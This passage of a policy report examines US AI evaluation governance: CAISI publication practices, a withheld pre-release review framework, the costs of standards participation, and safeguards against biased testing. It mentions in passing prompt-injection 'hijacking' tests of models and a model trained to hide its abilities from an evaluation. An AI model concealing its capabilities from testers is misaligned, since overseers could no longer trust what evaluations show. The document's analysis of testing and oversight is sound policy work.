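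The ABC News claim in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 that month. CAISSI released its draft guideline on uplift in late November. The pause may have covered only some reports, or officials may have made exceptions.

Both July assessments were of Chinese models. This could reflect a policy of publishing only what makes American companies look good. It may also have a more innocent explanation, since GLM-5.2 was already an open-weight model and Kimi K3 was due to become one, so no agreement with an American developer prevented publication. Proving bias would require an unfavourable report on an American model that officials held back. The closest known case is the unpublished report on the 2024 Arlington exercise, but the claim that it was withheld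 for political reasons comes from unnamed sources.

In the most recent claim, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. None of these accounts describes an official changing a test result.

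### What did the government refuse to release?

The secrecy around the framework for reviewing new models is better documented, because the evidence includes a letter from the government. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that often opposes the Trump administration, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August 2026 and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the organisation wanted to know the framework's contents, the companies taking part and its legal authority.

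The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce the key documents despite the agreement.

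According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government refused in a letter dated 30 October to release any of the 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and said that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The records include the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld this document under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and certain privileged or internal government communications.

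Secrecy is sensible for the hacking test, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. Keeping the deadlines, the legal basis and the way a company can challenge a decision from the public is much harder to justify. The exemption for internal communications usually protects drafts and advice, so it is also a surprising choice for a finished policy. But a judge who rejected that exemption could still accept that the document is properly classified.

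The secrecy is documented, but it doesn't prove that anyone has interfered with a result. The framework is also separate from the standards on AI security testing. NIST publishes its drafts on attacks and control overlays, and people can object to them. A company under review has fewer ways to object, and the dispute over whether the reviews amount to licensing is hard to settle while the framework's text is secret.

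### Who can afford to take part?

Commenting on a NIST draft takes time but no money, whereas taking part in ISO can involve fees. Only one organisation per country can join ISO, and its fee rises with the size of the country's economy. Countries can choose a cheaper class of membership with fewer rights. Companies and charities take part through their national body, which may charge them. BSI doesn't charge its committee members, but the American committee on AI collects an annual fee.

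The larger cost is usually people's time. Suppose a small patients' charity wants to influence the red-teaming specification. It sends one employee to two meetings a year at $3,000 each, and she spends a day a week on drafts and comments. If employing her costs $80,000 a year, the charity spends $6,000 a year on travel and $16,000 on her time. Over the 32 months planned for the project, that comes to almost $59,000. About half of the people at a typical SC 42 meeting attend online. If she did too, the charity would save the travel money but still pay nearly three-quarters of the total.

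A large AI company can treat this as a normal business expense and may earn the money back if the final text suits its product, but the charity gets no such return. A government grant can make a large difference. ETRI's editor, for example, had public funding for work on an earlier part of the series.

People who don't take part may have to pay to read the finished standards. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI, costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. The overview of AI testing explains how to apply the separate 29119 series, so a reader might need to buy several documents. Five at that price would cost about 1,000 francs, which is trivial for a bank but enough to put off a student or journalist who wants to check a company's claims. NIST and ETSI publish their texts for free.

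Several groups are largely missing from the process. SC 42 has 75 participating and observing countries, so more than 100 others have no formal role. The published percentages from the British consultation imply that at most about one organisation had its headquarters outside Europe, North America and Asia. Only US residents could join the online round before the Arlington exercise. Employees who read an assistant's summaries and citizens whose records an agent might leak rarely take part except through someone who speaks for them.

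This can make the tests worse as well as less fair. The international joint exercise on agents found that automated judges were weak in languages such as Kiswahili, but only because speakers of those languages checked the results. A committee without such speakers could easily approve a scoring method that works well in English but badly for a hospital in Kenya.

The best argument against broad participation is that most people have no view on how to count partial success in a hijacking test, and a committee of thousands would never finish. Experts can also consider the interests of people who are absent, but only if someone involved knows what those interests are. For example, a patient might care more about one leaked diagnosis than about a hundred misfiled appointments, and a software tester might not think to count them separately.

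### Which safeguards help?

Four safeguards are supposed to deal with these problems, and each leaves large gaps.

| Safeguard | Industry influence | Dependence on developers | Political direction | Unequal participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest rules for FFRDCs | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Published comments | Partly | No | No | No |
| Consensus and balance rules | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
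| Independent replication | Partly | After release | After release | No |

An FFRDC gets unusual access to sensitive data from the government and its suppliers. In return, American purchasing rules have long required it to act objectively and independently in the public interest, be free from organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. It also generally can't compete with companies for ordinary federal contracts, so MITRE has less reason than a security company to recommend red teaming just to sell it.

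But the disclosure goes to the agency that funds the centre, not to the public, so the rules do not protect a centre from the government's own preferences. They also do not stop a centre from favouring its own ideas. MITRE had an interest in building its reputation when it suggested ATLAS as a common method for federal red teaming, even though it had no product to sell.

Published comments make industry influence visible. Because NIST posts the comments on agents unredacted, anyone can count the commenters and see that GoDaddy recommended a system based on domains. The British government published only a summary of its consultation, so the public can't do the same for the red-teaming provision. Even a complete docket shows only who asked for something, not whom the drafters listened to, and it would omit David Sacks's phone call to the president.

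Consensus rules give opponents some power to resist. In ISO and IEC committees, each country has at most one vote, so neither the US government nor a single company can push a text through alone. A multinational company can still send experts through several national bodies. ANSI limits interest groups more directly. For American National Standards, no single interest group may normally hold a majority on the body that approves a standard, or more than a third of the seats if the standard concerns safety. If the 71 listed commenters had formed such a body, with all of industry counted as one group, industry would have exceeded both limits. In practice, ANSI separates producers from users, so a bank that buys AI would be counted in a different group from the companies that sell it.

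Balance rules can't bring in groups that can't afford to take part. The European Union deals with this more directly by helping to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in European standards work. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public has a right of access to certain harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The ruling should help people who want to read the AI Act's harmonised standards, but it doesn't cover ordinary ISO texts.

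Independent replication is the strongest protection against a biased result. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than American ones served the government's interests. But the models are open-weight and CAISI's version of AgentDojo is free, so a sceptic can run a similar test. Other testers can also reveal what an official report left out, as Google DeepMind did when it hijacked Kimi K3.

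Replication is much harder when the test is private, as HijackEval is, and impossible for outsiders when the model is unreleased. A second government institute could repeat some of those tests, as UK AISI and its American counterpart have done with shared work, if the developer gives both institutes access and at least one is free to publish.
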